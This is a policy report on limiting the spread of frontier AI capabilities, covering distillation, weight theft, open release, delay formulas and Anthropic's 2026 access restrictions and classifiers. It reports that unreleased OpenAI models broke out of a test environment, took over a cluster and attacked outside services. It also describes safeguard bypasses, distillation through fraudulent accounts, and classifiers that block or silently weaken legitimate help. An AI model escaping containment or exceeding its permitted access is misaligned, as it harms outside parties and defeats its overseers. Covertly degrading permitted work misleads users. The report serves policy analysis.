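# Limiting the Spread of Frontier AI Capabilities: The Available Measures and the Case for Starting Security First

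## How advanced AI capabilities spread

Nonproliferation of frontier AI is the effort to slow the spread of the most dangerous AI capabilities from the few developers that first have them to other states, companies, criminals and terrorists. The term comes from nuclear policy, where it covers the treaties, inspections and trade controls that keep more countries from getting nuclear weapons. In AI it covers a looser set of measures, including limits on who may use a model, decisions about whether to publish one, protection against spies, and export controls (laws requiring a government licence to provide goods, software or technology to foreign recipients). Each measure addresses a different way capabilities spread, so blocking one can leave the others open.

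### Why training is expensive and copying is cheap

A frontier model is an AI model at least as capable as the best models that existed when its developer made it. Capability is hard to write into law, so policy proposals often use the amount of computation in training as a proxy. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets the threshold at training runs larger than any before, which at the time meant 10^26 FLOP (arithmetic operations on a chip). The IAEA is the international nuclear inspectorate, and the NPT is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

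Training a model means repeatedly adjusting a very large set of numbers to improve the model's output. The finished numbers are called its weights. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them, according to the market research firm Counterpoint Research (2026). At one byte each, they take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit connection in a little over six hours. Running a model of that size still takes a lot of expensive hardware, though far less than training it. Anyone with a copy can also alter the model, including by removing its developer's safeguards.

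Producing those numbers costs far more. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* that the cost had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years, and projected that the largest models would cost more than a billion dollars to train by 2027. Even that excludes most of the cost of development. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and only about a tenth of it on the final runs that produced released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. Spending has risen steeply since. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute (chips and processing time) and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026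 alone, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. That total covers all of the company's computing, not only training.

A thief who copies the weights avoids this entire expense, and a competitor who learns which ideas worked can skip many of the failed experiments. If followers save money this way, they should spend a larger share of their research computing on final runs than leaders do. Denain and Wu checked this prediction against two Chinese companies that had published accounts. MiniMax fitted it, with about 23% spent on final runs, but Z.ai spent about 12%, much like OpenAI. Three companies are too few to establish how much followers save.

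### The routes to a new actor

Most people get a frontier capability through the developer's service. The weights stay on the developer's computers, and the customer sends requests through an app or a programming interface. This is the only route the developer can close afterwards, because it can still refuse requests, watch for misuse or cancel the account. But a criminal who uses a false identity and gets around the safeguards has the capability for as long as the account lasts.

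The same service can also give users a lasting copy of some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do this to make small, cheap versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic objects partly on commercial grounds, because distillation costs a fraction of what independent development would, and partly on safety grounds, because the copy may lack the original's safeguards. A later joint advisory from three US security agencies (the NSA, CISA and the FBI), *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns …* (2026), added Alibaba, StepFun and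 Z.AI to the list and reported that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Distillation still requires chips, engineers and a decent model to start from, so companies and states can use it, but it is of little use to a terrorist cell.

Obtaining a model takes much less effort when its developer publishes the weights. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and no one can recall the copies. Users can also remove the guardrails on such models, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes. Published models trail the best closed ones, which has limited the danger so far. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models,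 had estimated the gap at four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the institute and its American counterpart, found that Kimi K3 performed well below the newest frontier models on hacking tasks.

Theft has no such lag. Someone who steals weights, by breaking into a network, recruiting an employee or gaining physical access to the machines, immediately has the current frontier models, possibly including some the developer has judged too dangerous to release. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes AI data centres as likely and tempting targets for China and Russia.

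Algorithmic insights, which are research methods that give more capability for the same compute, also spread, through papers, rumours and people changing jobs. Sometimes just learning that something is possible is enough to point a rival in the right direction. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thought leaks of these insights were the most urgent to address. *Lock down the labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, argued that research secrets would soon be worth more than a computing cluster ten or a hundred times larger, and needed protection years before the weights did. However, an insight is of little use to someone without the chips to apply it.

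The remaining route is independent development, in which an actor trains its own model with its own chips, data and researchers. It is the slowest and most expensive, and for now only well-funded companies and states can take it.

A capability can spread by several of these routes in turn. If the agencies are right about Kimi K3, Moonshot extracted some of Claude's abilities through Anthropic's own service, added them to a model it trained itself, and was then due to release that model as a free download. Blocking a Chinese company's accounts may therefore also limit the capabilities available to criminals, who would never have run a distillation campaign themselves.

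*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades many of the corresponding measures by how ready the technology is. "High" means that no technical hurdle remains, and "medium" means that implementing the measure would take significant effort.

| Route | What the new actor gets | Measure that addresses it | Readiness, per Barnett and colleagues |
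|---|---|---|---|
| Use through a service | Use that the developer can end | Vetted access (customers whose identity and purpose the developer has checked) and safeguards | High for vetted access |
| Distillation | Some of the abilities, in a model of its own | Detecting and blocking bulk extraction | Not graded |
| Published weights | A permanent copy, usually months behind the frontier | Withholding the weights of dangerous models | High |
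| Stolen weights | A permanent copy of the frontier | Security for weights | Medium |
| Leaked or published methods | A recipe that still needs compute | Secrecy about research | Medium |
| Independent development | A model of its own | Export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | High for tracking chip shipments, medium for restricting equipment |

The grades are preliminary and cover only technology. For example, withholding model weights requires no new technology, but no American law can make a Chinese company do it.

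### Three aims that call for different measures

People who favour nonproliferation may want to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and criminals, to keep a lead over rival states, or to gain time to prepare. They often argue for one of these goals when they have another in mind, and a measure that works very well for one can be nearly useless for another.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes between policies that target the frontier, meaning whatever the best models are at the moment, and policies that target a fixed capability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox. The frontier gets more expensive every year, while better methods and chips make any fixed capability cheaper to reproduce. Toner estimates that it often takes only a couple of years for a task to move from a world-class computing cluster to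 a high-end gaming chip.

Stopping terrorists is a fixed-capability problem. A model that can help someone engineer a virus is dangerous even if it is two years old and no longer the best in the world. Terrorists and criminals are unlikely to train large models or penetrate a well-defended laboratory. They use AI services and download models that others have published, so the relevant measures are safeguards, vetted access and restraint in publishing weights. Toner points out that export controls on chips are useless against someone with eight processors in a basement.

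Keeping a lead over a rival state is a problem of frontier capabilities, and the rival has money, engineers and intelligence services. Its progress depends on whether it can assemble hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, and whether it can steal model weights or methods instead of developing its own. Identity checks on customers will hinder it mainly when it tries to distill existing models. The relevant measures are therefore chip controls, security and action against distillation.

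When the goal is to give defenders time to prepare, delay (the time between a capability's first appearance and the day a given actor obtains it) is valuable only if they use it. Toner calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" and would use it for measures such as better security at power and water companies, screening of DNA orders and stockpiles of protective equipment. Any measure that postpones wide availability helps, as do early tests that warn of what is coming. A six-month lead over a rival, by contrast, may be worth having even if defenders do nothing in that time.

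Published plans combine these aims. A list of recommendations from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts chip controls and action against distillation under a single heading about extending the American lead to gain time and leverage. Investment in resilience has a separate heading. This plan is coherent in treating the lead as a means of gaining time, but it would be a poor guide for someone whose main worry was bioterrorism.

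The aims can also conflict. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider a world in which states restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that gets too far ahead. For this balance to last, laboratories need security strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough for foreign governments to observe their work and interfere with it. Someone who wants a national lead, however, most wants to keep foreign governments out.

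### The nuclear comparison

The best-known attempt to apply nuclear policy to AI is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. Its three parts are competitiveness, nonproliferation, and deterrence between great powers through the threat of sabotage. The nonproliferation part concerns only rogue actors, since deterrence is meant to deal with rival states. It relies on three methods. Compute security means knowing where advanced chips are and keeping them from rogue actors. Information security means protecting model weights and, in the summary by Barnett and colleagues, research secrets. AI safeguards are technical measures that make a model less likely to help an attacker.

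Compute compares well with nuclear weapons because in both cases a government can act on a scarce physical input without having to control what people know. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which few facilities can make and which inspectors can count. A frontier model needs advanced chips, and Barnett and colleagues note that production is concentrated in dozens of highly advanced plants, which depend on specialised machines and materials. The data centres are also hard to hide and expensive to build. Epoch AI estimates the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt site at $38 billion.

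The comparison with nuclear material fails for model weights because weights can be copied. Stolen plutonium is missing from the stock, and the smuggler can sell it only once. A thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer may never find out, and the thief can supply any number of others at almost no cost. Authorities can sometimes track down and recover fissile material, but they can't be sure of having recovered every copy of a file. Safeguards on AI models also have no close nuclear counterpart, because nuclear states do not rent out supervised use of their warheads, while AI developers do something like that with their models every day.

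The comparison between chips and uranium, the stronger half of the nuclear analogy, also weakens over time. Toner asks the reader to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until the traces in a large plot of land would be enough. Controls would have to reach further into ordinary life and would still become less effective. Roughly the same thing happens to chip controls as a given AI capability takes fewer chips to develop, which is why Toner rejects indefinite nonproliferation as a goal. Chip controls can be tightened or loosened as circumstances change, but protection for model weights has to be working before a dangerous model exists, because a single successful theft cannot be undone.

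### Lead time

How early work on a measure must begin depends on its lead time, the time between deciding on it and the day it works. A developer can withhold a model immediately, but security good enough to stop a determined state takes longer. Lisa Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a task force of about 40 people from across the industry that aimed to give American laboratories the option of Security Level 5, the top of a scale for protecting weights, within three years. IFP argued in a 2025 proposal that if national security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the United States would still be "years away" from managing it. Both estimates should be tested because they come from people campaigning for the work to begin.

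Work on security against theft by states has to start first if all the measures are to be ready when a dangerous model arrives. This security depends on buildings, chips and vetted staff that take years to put in place, while most other measures can begin to work much sooner after a decision to adopt them.

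## Estimating how much delay is possible

An actor's delay is the time it needs by the quickest route still open to it. Suppose a company would take two years to train its own equivalent of a frontier model, but can download one after six months. Its delay is six months. As a formula,

D = min(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ)

where each t is the time from the capability's first appearance until the actor could have it by one particular route. Closing the quickest route helps only until the next quickest takes over. If the same company could distil the model in eight months, stopping the download gains two months. Closing a slower route gains nothing while the quickest stays open.

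Each actor needs a separate estimate, because few actors can use every route. Leaked research methods speed up independent development, so the estimate for that route should include their effect.

### Why old capabilities spread while leaders pull ahead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of better chips and methods. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more actors can afford it. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model each year, which benefits the largest developers too.

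Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large developer, a company with a moderate budget and an individual. At first, none of them can train a model with some capability X. As efficiency improves, the large developer becomes able to train one, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual can, the other two can train much stronger models. The example keeps all three budgets constant. Pilz and colleagues note that, in practice, large developers have raised their spending faster than others and increasingly keep their best methods to themselves, so their lead can grow.

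The lead shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and bigger budgets have improved them little since. Dangerous capabilities could have a similar ceiling. Once a model gives a novice all the help a particular attack requires, a better model adds little to the danger.

A country can therefore stay ahead of its rivals while losing exclusive control of every capability its models had a few years earlier. If the aim is to stop terrorists, the access effect determines how much time is available.

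### A formula for independent development

Suppose a model costs C to train today, an actor can spend B, and the cost of the same capability falls by a factor of r every year. After t years the cost is C divided by r to the power t. The actor can afford the model when that equals B, which gives

t = ln(C/B) / ln(r)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Take a model that costs $1 billion and a rate of r = 3. It comes within a $100 million budget after about 2.1 years and a $10 million budget after about 4.2 years. These costs are illustrative and do not describe any particular model. The rate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, who found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is close to a threefold fall each year.

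Because of the logarithm, even large differences in cost cause modest delays. At r = 3, doubling the price an actor pays for compute adds less than eight months. Each tenfold increase adds 2.1 years, whether the actor starts with $100 million or $1 million.

Falling hardware prices shorten the wait further. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Multiplying the two rates gives r = 3.9, which reduces the waits to 1.7 and 3.4 years. Two older cases that Pilz and colleagues cite are consistent with this. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, so the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. In 2022 the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, for a tenth of the original price, which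 implies a yearly fall by a factor of about 3.2.

C covers only the final training run. If an actor with $100 million divided its research computing as Z.ai or MiniMax did, it would have only $12 million to $23 million for that run and would wait 3.4 to 4 years at r = 3. A growing budget shortens the wait. A company that doubles its spending every year closes a tenfold gap in 1.3 years. The actor also has to carry out the run, which Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) assumes takes about three months.

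### How fast costs are falling

The least certain number in the formula is r. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the improvement in the efficiency of training methods at two- to sixfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a model to reach a given benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. After adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware, it attributed about a threefold fall a year to better algorithms. These figures are for using models, not training them, so they support the training estimates only indirectly.

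Newer estimates for training are higher. In February 2026 Epoch AI reviewed the evidence and gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the rate lies between 2 and 50. This guess includes post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to reason or follow instructions, which the 2024 study left out. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimated how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing level of capability falls, which is the rate that matters most for proliferation. For each level, it drew a line through the models that had set a new record for the least training compute. The median slope for models from 2023 to 2025 was sixteenfold a year, and a weighted average was about sixtyfold. It forecast twentyfold for the following year, with an 80% range of 2 to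 200.

| Yearly fall in cost (r) | Source of the rate | Wait with $100 million | Wait with $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 3.9 | The same, with cheaper hardware | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess | 1 year | 2 years |
| 20 | MIRI's forecast | 9 months | 1.5 years |
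| 50 | High end of Epoch AI's range | 7 months | 1.2 years |

The highest rates are somewhat doubtful. Each line is based on only a few models, and Epoch AI notes that the method has produced figures as absurd as 30,000-fold a year. Developers also tune models to do well on popular benchmarks, which makes the smaller models look more capable than they are.

Distillation also complicates the figures, because researchers usually count the compute used to train the small model but not the compute used to train the large model it learned from. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. Some of the measured fall in required compute may therefore come from copying stronger models. If so, developers who prevented distillation would also slow that fall. The older rate of 3 covers only pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of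 training, so it is safer for estimating how long an actor would take without distillation.

Small developers may also gain less from new methods than large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) retrained older and newer kinds of language model at various sizes. Most of the improvement came from the move to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and from a better balance between model size and training data. At the smallest scale, all the innovations it tested together reduced the compute needed only about eightfold, far less than the savings it estimated for large models. This would mean a longer wait for someone with a small budget. However, the experiments were tiny by current standards, and Epoch AI notes that the conclusions about large models extrapolate across five orders of magnitude.

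The formula also assumes that r stays constant, which may not hold if AI systems take over more of the research. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulated AI progress without any more chips or human researchers, and progress kept accelerating in 49% of runs. The largest source of uncertainty was the rate of efficiency progress, for which existing estimates differ by a factor of ten. A planner who needs a single number could use r = 10, but should check whether the plan still works if the wait is half as long.

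### How far open-weight models lag

Most actors will never need to train a copy, because someone else will publish one. The delay before publication is easier to measure. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its earlier analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, had found an average of three months.

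The measure uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, the analysts took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated the index many times on random samples of the benchmark results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the leading model in at least 5% of the samples. This test is generous to open models, and the lag rises to six months if the open model must have the higher score outright.

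Epoch AI gives two reasons why even this may understate the gap. The leading companies do not always release their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot prepare for. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by eight to ten months on private ones and four to six months on public ones.

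The lag behind the frontier also varies by model in government tests. CAISI (2026), the American counterpart of the UK's AISI, tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026. Its overall capabilities were similar to those of a closed model six months older, and its hacking abilities to those of one four months older. An earlier CAISI evaluation put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

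The four-to-seven-month lag in cyber capabilities, mentioned in the previous section, comes from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The networks had no active defenders. AISI also did little to adapt its tests to the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated their capabilities.

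These comparisons show how long open models took to match earlier closed ones, but not how long they will take to match the newest. AISI warns against assuming that open models will soon repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models made in April 2026. By October, though, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 had kept the cyber lag to the six to seven months already mentioned. Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

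A reasonable planning range is four to ten months, nearer four for hacking and nearer ten for abilities that public benchmarks measure poorly. Getting hardware to run the models need not add much to this, since Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. The lag also depends on companies continuing to publish open models, and Epoch AI reported in April that Alibaba, one of the main publishers, was showing signs of favouring closed releases.

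For a rival state, the gap between countries is more informative than the gap between open and closed models. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. This lag reflects whatever combination of independent research, copying and theft Chinese developers have used, so it does not measure how long independent development alone would take.

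### What theft and open release do to the estimate

Consider again the $1 billion model, with r = 3. One actor is a state-backed company with $100 million to spend and access to an intelligence service. The other is a private group with $10 million and no ability to steal weights. Assume that spies could take the weights a month after training ends, that someone publishes an equivalent open model after six months, and that distillation would cut the cost of training a copy to a fifth. Epoch AI thinks several-fold savings are plausible across a broad range of abilities, though the evidence is weak and very small copies lose much of the original's ability.

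| Route | State-backed company | Private group |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | 1 month | Not available |
| Open release | 6 months | 6 months |
| Distillation | 8 months | 33 months |
| Independent training | 25 months | 50 months |

With every route open, the company waits one month instead of 25. The group waits six months instead of 50, and its small budget does not affect that wait.

Stopping the open release would delay the group by 27 months, until distillation became affordable. It would not delay the company, which could still steal the weights. Protecting the weights would delay the company by five months, until the open release. Delaying it by the full 25 months would require preventing theft, open release and distillation. Raising the cost of the company's chips would lengthen only the two slowest routes, so it would make no difference unless theft and open release were both prevented.

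If the thief sold or leaked the weights, the group could have them within weeks too, however well other developers restrain their own releases.

Theft is also a matter of chance, so a single delay estimate doesn't show how much the outcome can vary. Suppose the company has a 30% chance of stealing the weights in any given year, and its only other route is independent training. It then has about a 53% chance of stealing them before it can afford to train the model itself, and its average delay falls from 25 months to about 18. For a capability that must not spread at all, this average understates the damage, because theft ends the delay early more than half the time.

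### The case for a temporary delay

If costs keep falling, no limit on a fixed capability will last. If they fall tenfold each year (r = 10), a model that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 million after three years and $1,000 after six. Pilz and colleagues doubt that even global coordination and strict oversight of compute could fully control the spread. On this view, effort spent on restrictions would be better spent preparing for a world in which everyone has the capability.

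This is a good argument against relying on restrictions indefinitely, but a much weaker one against using them for a limited time to gain what Toner calls an adaptation buffer. The performance effect makes that time more useful. Pilz and colleagues point out that the leading developers have stronger models than the actors who are catching up, and can use them to find and repair weaknesses before those actors exploit them.

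In software security, for example, even a few months of delay could matter. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could take security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users and turn them into working attacks for about $1,000 each. A browser maker that had learned of this ability from a closed model six months earlier could have used the time to shorten the gap between publishing a fix and shipping it.

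Biological threats are harder to defend against. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Defenders would also need laboratories, factories and trials, which take longer than the time by which open models currently lag. A delay of several years would help far more, but under the assumptions above, even the group with $10 million would have to wait that long only if nobody published an equivalent model.

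## Restricting who can use a model and what they can copy from it

A developer that has not published a model's weights can keep the model for its own staff, share it with a few partners, sell it to vetted customers, or sell it to everyone and filter dangerous requests. It can also offer the same model to different groups on different terms, as Anthropic did in 2026.

| Choice | What it stops | What it leaves open | Main cost | Speed |
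|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Misuse and copying by outsiders | Theft, and accidents caused by the model itself | No sales, and no help for outside defenders | Immediate |
| Selected partners | Misuse and bulk copying by the public | Theft, and misuse by a partner's staff | Most defenders have no access | Weeks to admit partners, hours to remove them |
| Vetted customers | Use by anonymous or plainly unsuitable people | False identities, and qualified people with harmful aims | Paperwork, delay and less privacy | Months to set up, hours to revoke |
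| General release with safeguards | Most requests for dangerous help | Ways around the filters, and copying | Blocked or weaker answers to harmless requests | Weeks or months to build filters, hours to withdraw the model |

Keeping a model internal is the easiest option to apply, because the developer only has to delay the launch. However, IFP warns that a widening gap between a company's internal models and the public ones could give that company large advantages in business, hacking or persuasion. An internal model can also do damage from inside the company. IFP reports that in July 2026 several instances of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face.

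### Selected partners: Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic considered its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous to sell openly. Though it was a general-purpose model, its programming skill made it unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Anthropic gave access for defensive work to 11 outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised all these organisations up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

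Anthropic expected similar abilities to spread soon and wanted defenders to have them first, which applies Toner's idea of an adaptation buffer. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. It found another in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. By 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations.

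A count of flaws does not show how many an older model would have found with the same effort. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review of the public evidence, Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in locating them. Defenders mainly need to locate flaws to repair them, while attackers also have to turn a flaw into a working attack. If Epoch AI is right, the model improved most in the skill that matters most to attackers. This strengthens the case for restricting it and weakens the case that the partners gained something an older model could not have given them. However, a working attack also helps defenders show that a flaw is serious.

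The size of the jump also suggests how long the head start could last, since an ability seven months ahead of trend in April would otherwise have appeared in about November. IFP expects that Chinese organisations will be able to run a model as capable as Mythos by the end of 2026, nearly nine months after the Glasswing announcement. It also estimates that AI hacking abilities double about every five months, so even defenders who use the head start well will soon need to prepare for more capable models.

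By June the programme covered about 200 organisations. Everyone else benefited only when those organisations repaired a product and its users installed the update.

### General release with safeguards: Claude Fable 5

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Glasswing, Anthropic released a stronger model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted users, while Claude Fable 5 went on general sale. Both use the same underlying model, but Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explains that Fable 5 passes some risky requests to a weaker model.

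Smaller AI systems called classifiers make that decision. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the classifiers flag requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, distillation and building frontier AI. Fable 5 can then refuse the request or pass it to Claude Opus 4.8, in which case the user sees a message that the weaker model is answering.

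The classifiers are set to block many requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a safety margin. A request must look clearly safe to get through, so someone who gets slightly past the filter usually reaches only harmless material. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The classifiers mostly affect honest users. Anthropic said the fallback to Opus 4.8 occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions, according to CMOtech UK. If one session in 10,000 is malicious, and the classifiers catch 99% of those and flag 5% of all sessions, then about 998 of every 1,000 flagged sessions are innocent. A narrower filter would flag fewer innocent sessions but miss more attacks, and this trade-off is hard to avoid when attackers are rare.

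Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch", as Silicon Canals reported. Critics objected more strongly to a rule under which Fable 5, at launch, gave people building frontier language models worse help without telling them. Someone who doesn't know an answer has been weakened may rely on it instead of going elsewhere, as they could after an open refusal.

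Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier and narrowed it later. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. In the month before launch, the company also doubled the number of people working on cyber safeguards by moving staff from other teams. A company without a safeguards team and earlier classifiers to build on would probably need much longer.

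Withdrawing the models took far less time. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including the defenders in Glasswing. General access to Fable 5 did not return until 1 July. A developer can cut off all access within hours, but it can cut off specific users only if it already knows who they are. It therefore has to build identity checks before an emergency.

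The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic later found that weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the one working attack in the report. If these findings are right, the suspension prevented little harm. Anthropic is not a neutral judge of its own product, but CAISI, which tested the safeguards before and after the repair, agreed that they were extremely strong. The repair blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts ordinary programming work more often.

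Neither the industry nor the government had an agreed standard for how serious such a bypass must be to warrant withdrawing a model. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have begun to draft one. Their proposal would score a bypass on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must still do, and how easily others could discover it.

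### Vetted customers

Filters work worst when the same request could serve either medicine or a weapons programme. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several such cases in biology. In one, a researcher outside the United States was studying how bird flu adapts to mammals. The filters on stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help.

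In another case, the filters did not stop Claude Opus 5 from drafting an entire grant application about orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in roughly an hour. The application came from a state-linked laboratory, and its stated aim was to understand how to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen it. Two projects to redesign toxins also went largely unhindered, because Anthropic had built the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, and the people on these projects were experts working on new compounds.

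Anthropic concluded that a filter cannot determine a user's intentions and that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer frontier biology abilities. Silicon Canals reported that approved biologists could already apply for Mythos 5. For security professionals, Anthropic expanded its Cyber Verification Program in October 2026. The programme now has three levels of access, each with fewer blocks than the public service. The Glasswing partners are moving to the level called Specialized Access.

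Vetting can confirm who someone is and what they say they are doing, but not what they will do with a model's answers. A qualified virologist at a real laboratory could pass every check and still misuse them. Keeping out people who fail vetting is also difficult. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that served dozens of life scientists, some of them at military institutions, but the operator returned within days.

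A developer therefore has to keep monitoring customers after giving them access, which means storing what they write. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* lists a mandatory 30-day retention period for all traffic to the two models. This is a burden for hospitals and law firms, many of which do nothing related to biology or hacking.

The available evidence suggests that these restrictions work against ordinary misuse. In all but one of the misuse cases that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, the actors used its older or smaller models. The exception was a distillation case involving Fable. However, Anthropic can report only the misuse it detected, and Mythos-class models were on general sale for only the last part of that period.

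### What distillation copies

Even a customer who never asks a dangerous question can distill a model. In the simplest version, a competitor saves the replies of the strong model (the teacher) to a large number of tasks, then adjusts the weights θ of its own model (the student) to make this sum as small as possible:

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here, x is the task, and the y's are the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the teacher's reply. Each p is the probability that the student assigns to the next token in that reply, given everything before it. A student that assigns high probabilities to the teacher's replies will write similar ones.

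The formula helps to explain why copiers want a model's reasoning. Current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The answer to a mathematics problem may be only a few tokens long and doesn't show how to reach it. The student can learn much more from the chain of thought, which may be thousands of tokens long and includes the choice of method, the mistakes and the checks.

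That reasoning is also expensive to produce. Developers teach it largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training strengthens whatever led to success. IFP describes distillation as a way to benefit from this work while using very little compute. The copier gets the successful approach without running the failed attempts.

Besides answers and reasoning, copiers collect long records of a model using tools or writing software. They also have the teacher model grade their own model's work and then train on the grades. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek did this with Claude. It also reported that Z.ai used Claude to filter training data, write tasks and build tests, and that Alibaba used it to help design its training systems. These last uses are more like engineering help than copying, and they would be valuable even if the student model were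 never trained on Claude's output.

A distilled copy is usually partial, because its maker sees only the text that the original model produces in response to the maker's own requests, not the model's weights. IFP notes that the smaller the copy (the "student") is relative to the original (the "teacher"), the less it gains, so chip controls that limit the student's size also make distillation less useful. In an April 2026 memo, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, wrote that copiers do not reproduce the full capabilities of American models but create similar models to sell at lower prices, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

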